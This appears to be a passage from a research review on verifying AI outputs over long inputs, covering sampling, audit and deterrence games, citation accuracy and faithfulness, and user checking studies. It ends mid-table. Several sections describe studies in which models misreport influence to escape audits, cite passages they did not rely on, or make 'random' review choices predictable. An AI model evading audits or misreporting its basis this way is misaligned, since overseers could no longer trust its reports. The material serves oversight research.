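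Elusion testing is now routine. In a case described in EDRM's *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (2026), both sides agreed that they had to test a statistically valid random sample of the documents coded as irrelevant. They disagreed about whether to also sample the documents coded as relevant and those excluded before the review began.

*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, explains part of the test's appeal. If relevant documents are very rare, a random sample of the whole collection must be huge to contain enough of them to estimate recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found. The elusion rate is easier to estimate, but it can be misleading without recall.

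Suppose a model sorts 100,000 documents, keeps 2,000 and discards 98,000. Reviewers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find nothing relevant. By the 3/b rule, the elusion rate is probably below 0.2%, which still allows for 196 relevant documents among those discarded. The model found at least 89% of the relevant documents if 1,600 of those it kept are relevant, but may have found as little as 51% if only 200 are, and the elusion test gives the same clean result in both cases. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have coded, both relevant and irrelevant.

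An elusion test gives an upper limit on how common omissions are, so it works best when a faulty search would have missed many things. It is a weak check on a claim that one particular thing is absent. If a model reports that no clause in a 300-page contract lets the buyer terminate, but one clause does, a lawyer who reads 30 pages at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

### Choosing where to check

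All of these estimates require random sampling, but it spends much of the budget on claims that hardly matter. An alternative is to check a claim whenever the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, exceeds the cost of checking. At the rates that Hendrycks and colleagues assumed for contract review, reading a page costs about $40 to $80. If there is a 1% chance that the model has misstated the buyer's debts by $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000, and the check is clearly worthwhile. A 1% chance of a $500 inconvenience over a wrong postal address is an expected loss of only $5, so that check isn't worthwhile.

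An overseer can sometimes save work by checking only the items that affect a particular decision. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) compared two procedures for reviewing 48 AI-written reports on forecasts of electricity demand in Singapore, to see which gave more correct answers. The procedures disagreed on only five reports. Rechecking those five proved an exact tie, because the other 43 answers were the same under both. When the researchers recomputed all 48, they found that each procedure had been right on only eight. Rechecking only the five disagreements could not have revealed that both procedures were usually wrong.

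An overseer who checks only the important or disputed claims learns little about the rest. The usual compromise is to check all of those claims and a random sample of the others.

### Checking the least confident claims first

A model can also help a reviewer choose which claims to check by giving a confidence level for each one. The reviewer starts with the least confident claims and stops at some cut-off. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much work this saves in six kinds of document task from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund, reconciling account balances and summarising a long filing. Four models did the tasks in three set-ups. The first was a plain request. In the second, the model had to cite a source passage and give a confidence level for each item, and to decline when the document did not support an answer. In the third, the model also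 had to check its own output in a second pass.

The aim was to leave no more than 1% of the items wrong after review. Ahuja chose the confidence cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Set-up | Share that a person must review | Error limit held | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
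| Citations, confidence and self-check | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The drop from 100% to 49% is less impressive than it looks. The 100% follows from the method, since a reviewer cannot rank items by confidence if the model states none. Requiring citations and confidence did not make the answers more accurate (94.8% of items were right, compared with 96.2% for the plain request). It did let a reviewer skip about half of the items, but in 3 of the 20 combinations of task and model this left more than 1% of them wrong.

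Testing the cut-off on new cases mattered because, if Ahuja had picked it with hindsight, the middle set-up would have seemed to need only 40% review. The study is small, with three runs of each combination, and the documents for four of the six tasks were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. Because of a mistake in the answer key, two models were at first marked wrong for correct answers. Ahuja noticed the mistake only because the results looked implausible.

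Stated confidence was least useful on long summaries, which also take the most work to check in full. A standard score for it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. On summaries of real filings, the average score was 0.52, so a reviewer who started with the least confident claims would have done hardly better than one who picked claims at random.

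An overseer must check more answers to test whether a model's confidence is informative than to test its accuracy. On a benchmark of 14,042 questions, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference is about 0.6 percentage points for accuracy and 2.8 for calibration.

### When the model influences what gets checked

If high confidence exempts a claim from review, training that penalises errors found in review also rewards a model for sounding confident. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem. A model reports how much each part of its input influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A verifier can test this by changing a part a few times and counting how often the answer changes, but it has the resources to test only some parts. The model's score falls by the square of the difference between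 the reported and measured influence.

Testing the parts that the model reports as most important can reward it for reporting that no part matters. Suppose changing a certain part changes the answer half the time, and the verifier tries three changes. An honest report of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average per test because the measurement is noisy. A model that reports 0 for every part escapes testing and loses nothing. If the chance of a test doesn't depend on the report, a false 0 loses 0.333 points per test, so honesty is the better choice.

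Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving part of the budget for checks that ignore the model's report. They prove that even a small reserve makes honesty a better strategy for the model than reporting 0 for everything. They also explained the payoffs to five commercial models and let them choose a strategy. When the checking rule changed, the models almost always switched between hiding and honesty.

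The random choice has to come from outside the model. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers told AI agents to send about 1% of customer requests, chosen at random, to human review. When the requests had no identifying numbers, four models selected none of 384. When the requests had numbers, the models selected 78 of 2,304, and every choice followed a simple rule, such as picking numbers divisible by 100. A customer who knew the rule and could control the number could avoid review.

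### Random checks as a deterrent

A system that adapts to checks may behave better because of checks that never reach most of its work. Economists study this with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, apply the idea to AI agents that report to one another. If a false report earns V when the receiver accepts it and costs L when an audit exposes it, and an honest report earns 0, then lying stops paying once the chance of exposure exceeds V/(V + L). (Their version also includes the cost of writing each report.)

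The chance of exposure is the audit rate multiplied by the chance that an audit finds the problem. In this example V is 1 point.

| Loss if exposed | What an audit does | Audit rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Checks everything and always finds the error | More than 5% |
| 19 | Checks 5 of 40 claims, 2 of them false | More than 21% |
| 1 | Checks everything and always finds the error | More than 50% |
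| 3 | Checks 5 of 40 claims, 2 of them false | No rate is enough |

A low audit rate works in the first row because the penalty is large and the audit is thorough. In the last row, a false report still gains 0.05 points on average even when the overseer audits every report, because five checks find the problem only 24% of the time. When inputs are long and the overseer can check only a few claims, the overseer may need a larger penalty or a more thorough audit.

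These calculations assume that the model responds to its average payoff. A model may do so if audit results feed into its training, or if it has information about the audits and takes them into account. A fine has no effect on a model that has fixed weights and no information about the fine.

Bańka and Chudziak ran a test in which one copy of GPT-4.1 proposed trades and another approved or rejected them, with 30% of the proposals audited. Fewer than 0.5% of the approved trades broke the rules, even when the proposer could gain 2 points by cheating and lose only 1 if caught. They attribute this to deterrence, but by their own condition, audits would deter cheating only if they exposed it more than two thirds of the time. With milder incentives, the share of bad approvals stayed below 1% even without audits. It is more likely that GPT-4.1 rarely tried to cheat.

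Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to score highly with a small reward model. Two stronger reward models audited a random share of its answers and fined those that the small one had rated much too highly. They compared audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, adjusting the fine so that the audit rate times the fine stayed constant. Under the simplest theory of deterrence, all three rates should work equally well.

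In practice, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66.6% of the time when no answers were audited, 67.2% when 2% were audited and 71.4% when 20% were audited. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to rare, very large penalties letting a few answers dominate a training update. Frequent audits also gave the model more accurate scores to learn from, but at a 5% audit rate, those scores without penalties improved the result by only 1.4 points. The models were small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

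They also tried auditing only the answers on which two small reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. This gave the best result, 73.1%, but the share of audited answers grew from the planned 5% to 8.2%, and the gain per audit was about the same as with random audits. Slightly more answers fell just below the threshold than with random audits, as would happen if the model were learning to avoid audits, but the difference could have been due to chance.

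### Random review of unflagged answers

An auditor has incentives too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which one model answers questions and a second, the auditor, decides whether to challenge each answer. If the auditor challenges everything, the first model has reason to behave well. The auditor then finds few errors and has less reason to challenge anything, so the first model can go back to giving bad answers.

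The first model and the auditor can reach a balance if each mixes its behaviour at random. Suppose the auditor loses 1 point for every challenge, gains 10 if the answer is bad and loses another 2 if it is good. When 75% of answers are good, the auditor scores the same on average whether or not it challenges, because the expected gain of 2.5 points equals the expected loss of 1.5 plus the fixed loss of 1. If the first model gains 1 point from a bad answer and loses 20 when caught, good and bad answers earn it the same on average when the auditor challenges 5% of answers. Doubling the penalty to 40 halves the audit rate to 2.5% but leaves the share of good answers at 75%. To raise that share, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. Agarwal and colleagues add that this balance is generally unstable, so training may never settle there.

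In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the auditor stopped working under one fixed set of rewards. At a check midway through training, it declined to challenge 99.7% of programs. When a controller kept adjusting the rewards, the share of problems that got a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. With the alternatives, it stayed near 60%. Each version had only one training run. On a separate test, the model trained with adjusted rewards refused so many problems that it solved fewer than a version trained with simple fixed rewards.

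Agarwal and colleagues also propose a protocol that doesn't depend on the auditor continuing to check carefully. The auditor flags suspected errors, and an expensive judge, such as a person or a debate, reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones. The random draw happens after the answer and the auditor's decision are final, and neither model can see it. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both models can lose points.

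With the same gain of 1 and loss of 20 as before, deterring bad answers requires that they be at least 5 percentage points more likely than good ones to receive a penalty. Suppose the judge condemns 80% of the bad answers it sees and 10% of the good ones, and reviews a random 5% of unflagged answers. If the auditor flags 60% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, about 50% of bad answers and 1.5% of good ones receive a penalty, a difference well above the required 5 points. If the auditor never flags anything, penalties come only from the random reviews, and the difference falls to 3.5 points. Bad answers would then have the higher expected payoff again, unless the judge reviewed more than about 7% of answers or the loss from a penalty rose to about 29.

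Random review therefore exposes some errors whatever the auditor does, but it may not expose enough to deter them. The protocol can also fail if the auditor flags good answers more often than bad ones, or if the judge is less accurate on the answers it receives than on answers in general. The judge may also be very expensive when inputs are long. Reviewing 5% of 1,000 reports on 300-page contracts means 50 full readings, which would cost at least $625,000 at $500 an hour.

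The reviews also give a biased estimate of the model's accuracy unless the overseer corrects for how answers were selected for review. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and the judge finds 40 of them wrong. The judge also reviews 45 of the 900 unflagged answers and finds 2 wrong. Of the 145 reviewed answers, 29% are wrong, but most were reviewed because the auditor had flagged them. Each reviewed answer from the unflagged group represents 20 answers, so the corrected estimate is 40 plus 40 errors, or 8% of all answers. Map makers correct areas measured from satellite images in a similar way. Half of the estimated errors come from the two wrong answers found in the unflagged group, and finding a third would have raised the estimate to 10%.

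## Evidence pointers and citations: how they are made and tested

An evidence pointer can save the overseer from reading the whole input only if the passage it points to supports the claim, and often it doesn't. Most of the research is about grounding citations, which are pointers that a model attaches to sentences in its text. Pointers can also be timestamps in recordings or marked regions of images.

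### How models produce citations

Two early systems were OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), which answered questions with the help of a web browser, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), which backed its answers with word-for-word quotes. In most later systems, a search program first retrieves the passages that look most relevant and the model writes from those, so it can't cite anything the search missed. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, found that the top five 100-word passages retrieved from Wikipedia contained only 56.8% of the answers to one set of questions.

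A model can cite sources as it writes, or write first and look for sources afterwards. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods using the 2023 version of ChatGPT. When the model had five passages and cited them as it wrote, the citations fully supported 73.6% of its sentences. When it answered from memory and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, the figure was 26.7%. The two methods produced about equally accurate answers. When the model could run new searches between sentences, the figure was 58.3%. The best method was to generate four answers and keep the one best supported by its citations, which raised the figure to 84.8%. The researchers chose and scored these answers with the same automatic measure, but human raters also saw an improvement.

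Attaching sources after the text is written works better if the model wrote from the source. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had GPT-4 summarise medical notes, split each summary into claims and match every claim to a passage in the note. Doctors found 129 of the 159 links completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Checking and correcting a summary with its links typically took them 10 to 25 minutes, although the summary had about 150 words and the note about 300.

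A model can also select quotations before it writes. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* by Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), GPT-4 answered questions by joining word-for-word quotes from supplied sources with as few other words as possible. About 82% of the words in these answers came from the quotes. GPT-4 then rewrote the answers more and more freely. Readers found the freer versions more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half.

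### Coarse and fine pointers

A pointer can lead to a whole document or to a few words. The table shows how much a person would still have to read with each kind of pointer in a 300-page contract. It assumes 500 words per page and uses the reading speed and price that Hendrycks and colleagues assumed.

| Pointer to | Time to read it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole contract | 25 to 50 hours | $12,500 to $25,000 |
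| One page | 5 to 10 minutes | $42 to $83 |
| A 100-word passage | 1 to 2 minutes | $8 to $17 |
| A 15-word quotation | 9 to 18 seconds | $1.25 to $2.50 |

*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found a median of 74 to 78 citations per report from a tool that answers scientific questions. Even if the cited passages were short enough to check in one to two minutes each, checking them all would take one to three hours.

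The last row of the table is too optimistic, because a reader usually needs some of the surrounding text to understand a quotation. Models also seem to cite single sentences poorly. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided long documents into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models cite the chunks by number. They compared only statements that cited similar total amounts of text. The citations scored best with chunks of four to eight sentences in 12 of 16 combinations of model and amount of text. Chunk size had little effect on whether the answers were correct.

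Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, which counts a chunk as relevant if any sentence in it is relevant. The measure of whether the cited text as a whole supports the statement does not have this bias. That measure fell at the largest chunk size in 14 of the 16 combinations, so the evidence against very large chunks is stronger than the evidence against single sentences.

Still, models asked to cite single sentences did not reliably choose one good sentence. For one group of statements, they cited about nine scattered sentences per statement, and only 30% to 39% of these were relevant. When Wang and colleagues checked 200 statements, they often had to read beyond the cited text if the chunks were one or two sentences long. With chunks of 16 or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part. A sensible compromise is to show the whole clause with the quotation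 highlighted.

### Does the passage exist, and does it support the claim?

A program can check that a quotation exists by searching the input for exactly the same words. This string match takes almost no compute and catches invented quotations. Some debate experiments use it to verify the quotations that models show a judge. It can wrongly reject a real quotation if, for example, a scanner misread a letter.

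Web addresses need a different test. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to open the addresses cited by ten systems and looked up those that failed in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not open, and 3% to 13% also had no archived copy, so they had probably never existed. The second range is approximate because the archive has not saved every real page. In a separate test, three models could use a tool to check their links, and the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%.

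The next test is entailment, meaning whether someone who knew only the cited passage could conclude that the claim is true. Gao and colleagues used a model trained for this task, while newer studies usually prompt a general language model as the judge. Some judges answer only yes or no. *CompareDR* (2026) has its judge choose among "supported", "partial", "contradicted", "insufficient material" and "not cited", and instructs it not to treat a page that failed to load as a contradiction. This distinction matters to an overseer because a missing page is not evidence against the claim.

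### Citation recall and precision, scored by hand

Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that count as relevant. Gao and colleagues count a citation as irrelevant if it can't support the sentence on its own and the other citations support the sentence without it. If a sentence is not fully supported, all of its citations score zero for precision.

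Suppose a model writes five sentences about the supply contract.

| Sentence | Cited clauses | Fully supported? | Citations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer may terminate on 60 days' notice. | 14 (grants this right) | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Late delivery costs the supplier 2% a week, up to 10%. | 9.1 (2% a week), 9.2 (10% limit) | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The buyer must pay within 30 days. | 6 (30-day deadline), 7 (bank details) | Yes | 1 of 2 |
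| The supplier must carry $5 million of insurance. | 18 (requires insurance, gives no amount) | No | 0 of 1 |
| English law governs the contract. | None | No | None |

Three of the five sentences are fully supported, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations pass, so precision is 67%. The citations to clauses 9.1 and 9.2 both pass because the second sentence needs both. The citation to clause 7 fails because clause 6 alone supports the third sentence.

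Small rule changes affect these scores. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research systems, gives half credit for partial support. If the insurance sentence earned half a point, recall would be 70%. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) splits sentences into smaller claims, so "the supplier must carry insurance" would pass and "the amount is $5 million" would fail.

*MMLongCite* (2025) counts a citation only if removing it would leave the sentence unsupported. If clause 7 repeated the 30-day deadline, Gao and colleagues' rule would accept both clause 6 and clause 7, for a precision of 5 out of 6. The stricter rule would accept neither, because each makes the other unnecessary, and precision would be 3 out of 6, even though a lawyer might well want both citations. *ALiiCE* (2024) points out that Gao and colleagues' rule can also reject useful citations. If the second sentence also cited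 a schedule that stated both late-delivery figures, clauses 9.1 and 9.2 would count as irrelevant.

Many recent studies instead test whether each cited source supports the whole sentence by itself. Clauses 9.1 and 9.2 would fail this test, and only two of the original six citations would pass. The same paragraph can score 60%, 67% or 33%, so a support rate means little unless readers know what the study counted.

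### Correctness and faithfulness

All of these tests measure citation correctness, which is whether the passage supports the claim. Citation faithfulness is whether the model relied on the passage to produce the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model had the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means retrieving passages and writing from them.)

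Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites an article that confirms it. The answer and citation look the same whether the model used the article or already knew the answer and then looked for a passage that matched. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization.

To detect it, they tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to cite its sources:

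1. The model answered real search questions from five retrieved passages.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
3. They ran the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

The added phrase proves nothing out of context, so a model that cites it is probably just matching words. Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was unrelated to the question, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of runs in which the phrase appeared in the new answer. If the other runs counted as passing the test, the 57% rate would fall to roughly 36% to 40%.

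Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and added a control by subtracting the rate at which the model would have cited the same document without the added words. For documents that the model had already cited for another sentence, the raw rate was 79% to 90% if any citation of the document counted. The control rate was 100%, so the high raw rate was not evidence of post-rationalization.

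The control rate was zero for relevant documents that the model had not cited for the claim. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though it still had the article.

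This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims in three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia results as roughly one in seven, but the combined rate is 12.9%, closer to one in eight. The missing control cannot explain why Wallat and colleagues found 57% for the same kind of document, because the control rate there is zero. The two studies used different models, phrases and counting rules, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

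Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. None cited measurably more faithfully. The largest improvement was 1.6 percentage points and the largest decline was 4.3, but the study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more. One agent did significantly worse on the web-based questions, by 3 points. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages, so the agents could not search as they had in training, and the result may not hold when they can search.

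Rewarding correct answers left the citations unchanged, which isn't surprising, since the agents weren't penalised for wrong citations. *DEEPRUBRIC* rewards citations that support their claims, but this doesn't distinguish a passage the model used from one it found afterwards. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding their test to training and penalising a model when its citation follows the planted words.

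These rates probably measure how easily matching words can attract a citation. They don't show that one in seven ordinary citations is unfaithful. As Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the altered passage does contain the model's words, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following the instruction to answer from the passages. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers cannot determine faithfulness from inputs and outputs alone and have to examine the model's internal computation.

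### When faithfulness matters to an overseer

If the overseer can read the cited passage and it settles the claim, faithfulness, meaning whether the model actually based the claim on that passage, hardly matters. For example, if clause 14 of a contract gives the buyer a right to terminate, the claim that the buyer has that right is correct even if the model guessed it from other contracts and found the clause later.

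Faithfulness matters more when the overseer treats citations as evidence of how the model worked. A model that relies on its memory of standard contracts may be right about 50 ordinary contracts and find a real clause to cite each time, but the overseer learns little from this about how it will handle an unusual one. A correct citation to a schedule also doesn't show that the model considered the rest of the schedule, which the overseer would want to know before accepting a summary or a claim that something is absent.

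Whether a model relied on the passage it cites also matters when the overseer can't judge the passage well. Wallat and colleagues give legal and medical documents as examples, because they are complex and a model's prior beliefs could affect its answer. An overseer who only half understands a clause may accept the citation because it looks like the basis of the model's conclusion.

### How often citations support their claims

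Recent measurements mostly concern deep-research systems, which search the web, often with several models working together, and write long reports with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public search and research systems on 303 questions. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from three open-source systems on 20 questions. The table also includes Wang and colleagues' result for long documents.

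| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations whose source supports the statement | 50% to 79% for five deep-research systems |
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited sources that support the claim | 39% to 77% for 11 commercial models |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences needing a citation whose sources support them | 59%, 29% and 7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Average of recall and precision, when citing single sentences | 0.47 to 0.63 for four open models |

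All four studies used language models as judges. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 cases and found a correlation of only 0.62. The judge used by Wang and colleagues exactly matched human scores 81% of the time. Small differences in score are therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another. *DeepTRACE* also gives the lowest deep-research figure as 50% in its results table but 40% in its text.

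It is hard to tell whether citations have improved. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), people judged the citations of four search engines and found that 74.5% supported their statements. Many newer rates are lower, but they are for longer reports, and models judged the citations. The newest commercial models are more capable than those tested here, so they may do better.

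Simple checks miss most of the failures. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, at least 94% of the commercial models' links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but many of those pages did not support the claim. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the links stayed relevant throughout.

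An unsupported sentence may still be true. Hirsch and colleagues traced each error back through the models that had passed information to one another. The system that scored 29% sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original sources. Statements with no basis in what the models had received made up about 11% of its errors, compared with about 31% for the system that scored 59%. By a rough calculation, that is about 8% of the first system's sentences and 13% of the second's, so the system with worse citations may have invented less. An overseer would still have to search for the evidence in either case.

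In a larger run, Hirsch and colleagues told the better system not to use information without citations. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, though some of the gain could be chance because the standard errors were 3 to 4 points. Precision was already 87.6%, so most of the system's citations were relevant, but many sentences lacked citations they needed.

Citations can also disappear during editing. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested how well deep-research systems revise their own reports. When one system, Sonar, revised its drafts after reflecting on them, 68% of the revised reports had no citations. Any check of the citations should therefore use the final version.

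### What a correct pointer cannot rule out

A quotation can match the source exactly and still mislead. Suppose clause 14 reads "If the supplier becomes insolvent, the buyer may terminate on 60 days' notice", and the model quotes only the second half. The quotation passes a string match, and also an entailment test if the judge sees only the quotation. For two systems, Hirsch and colleagues compared extracted passages with the full documents and found that 3.8% and 6.4% of the passages had lost necessary context. In the insolvency example, showing the whole clause would restore the missing condition.

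Citing the clause that grants a right to terminate would not help if clause 31 suspended that right for the first two years. The overseer can also ask the model to cite any exceptions, but an answer that there are none is itself a claim about what the contract does not contain.

Citation scores also ignore omissions. Unlike recall in a document search, citation recall covers only the sentences the model wrote, so a report with one correctly cited sentence scores 100% on both recall and precision. Gao and colleagues found that copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing it gave almost perfect citation scores, but the answers covered too little. They could detect this because they had reference answers, which an overseer usually lacks.

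Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured one kind of omission by asking deep-research systems questions with arguments on both sides, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. Depending on the system, 55% to 95% of the answers gave only one side. GPT-5's deep-research mode had the most accurate citations, but 55% of its answers were still one-sided.

Models may also give too few citations on questions where an overseer especially needs to know what the model read. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), models consistently failed to cite all the relevant documents, and they gave the fewest citations on yes/no questions. They tended to begin with an uncited "yes" or "no" and add citations only after a sentence or two. Many questions about contracts are yes/no questions, such as whether the buyer may terminate.

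## How people use pointers when they check

A pointer helps an overseer catch a wrong claim only if the overseer follows it. In a March 2024 experiment that Ding, Facciani and colleagues report in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some people got no citations, and others got one or five per answer. Each citation was a number that revealed a web address when the mouse passed over it. People looked at citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%, and more than half of the people with citations never looked at one. The share of answers that people checked against a source was probably lower, because people could see an address without reading the page.

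Unopened citations still affected people. They rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, even when Ding and colleagues had replaced the citations with random web addresses from other people's questions. Relevant citations raised trust more than random ones, but five citations raised it no more than one. People who looked at a citation trusted the answer less, though the experiment can't show which caused the other. The participants were paid $2 and had no stake in the answers, so a lawyer would probably check more often.

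People with more at stake skip checks too. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for tasks they had already planned, without telling them beforehand that the study was about checking. Several put off checking until they needed the information for a paper. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them anyway. One confirmed that a quotation was real and then didn't check the next two. When chatbots summarised papers, researchers checked some statements about papers they knew but often accepted summaries of unfamiliar ones, where they were least likely to notice a mistake without checking.

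Researchers who opened the source could not always confirm the claim. Some searched a paper for the chatbot's wording and found nothing, because the chatbot had paraphrased. Others found that a source with a relevant title did not support the claim. Chatbots only occasionally gave the page number of a quotation.

### An experiment with three kinds of aid

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, measured how well people judge answers when they do look at the evidence. They gave 162 people, recruited online, three general-audience articles about threatened animals. A language model had extracted five details from each article, such as the study's location and main finding, and participants marked each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect.

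On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers made the wrong ones by asking the same model for plausible but incorrect answers, then editing them to match the right ones in format and detail. For example, one article reported that feeding the predators of a Scottish grouse cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. The false version instead gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

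Each participant had one of three aids. One group could search the full article. Another had the three paragraphs that a simple search program picked as the best match for the words of the answer. The last group had a language model's explanation of the answer and could not see the article.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
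| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The last two rows are calculated from the rows above, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They give a false acceptance rate of about 26% with the full article, 19% with passages and 60% with explanations. Irons and colleagues also compared the groups directly on wrong answers and found that the explanation group did much worse than the others.

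Perfect judges would have accepted 70% of the answers. The explanation group accepted far more, but its overall accuracy was only 5 points below that of the full-article group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap was small because the explanation group accepted more wrong answers but rejected fewer right ones. Out of 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, people with explanations would accept about 18 of the wrong ones, compared with 8 for people with the full article, and would reject about 1 of the 70 right ones, compared with 6.

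Overall accuracy becomes even more misleading when errors are rare. If 5% of the answers were wrong and people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as before, accuracy would be about 95% with explanations, 90% with the full article and 84% with passages. Explanations would look like the best aid, even though people using them would miss three out of five wrong answers.

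The participants had little sense of the difference. Their average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups. People given explanations trusted them no more than others trusted the passages or the article, but they trusted the model that produced the answers more. Their trust in the model averaged 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for people given passages and 4.1 for people given the full article.

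### Answers that draw on several passages

Two of the five details, the location and the technology used, had short answers that a reader could confirm in one place. People judged these with similar accuracy whichever of the three aids they had. On the other three details, which were lists or summaries, people with the full article judged significantly more accurately than people with explanations. They also did better than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

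The groups also differed more in how often they accepted these longer answers, with people who had explanations accepting the most and people who had passages the fewest. Irons and colleagues suggest that when checking was hard, people with explanations accepted answers because it was easier, while people with passages rejected answers they couldn't fully confirm. For example, three paragraphs can show that an animal faces two of the three threats listed without mentioning the third, and they can't show that the list is complete.

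Rejecting a correct answer because one can't confirm it is usually safer than accepting a wrong one, but it creates more work. If someone had consulted the full article after every rejection in the passage group, the average time would have been about 49 seconds per answer, longer than starting with the article. With a longer input, checking the passages first would save time, because the passages stay short while the full text takes longer to read.

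The experiment used short articles, which is the main limit on what it shows about inputs that take a lot of effort to inspect. A person could find a detail in the full text in under a minute, so the full-article group's results are a poor guide to how someone would do with a 300-page contract. The participants were also members of the public who had no use for the data. The researchers excluded articles for which a participant had hardly opened the aid, so the results only cover cases where people used it.

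The explanations were also biased toward defending the answers. Participants read that "a different AI" would check each answer and say whether it was right, but the researchers had asked that model to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. A model asked to look for mistakes might have misled people less.

### Highlights that save time and hide errors

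*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested a pointer that works within a single screen. A model repeats the question with its key facts marked, then marks the places in its answer that use those facts. The reader sees each fact and the places that use it highlighted in the same colour. Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same answers without them.

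| Measure | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
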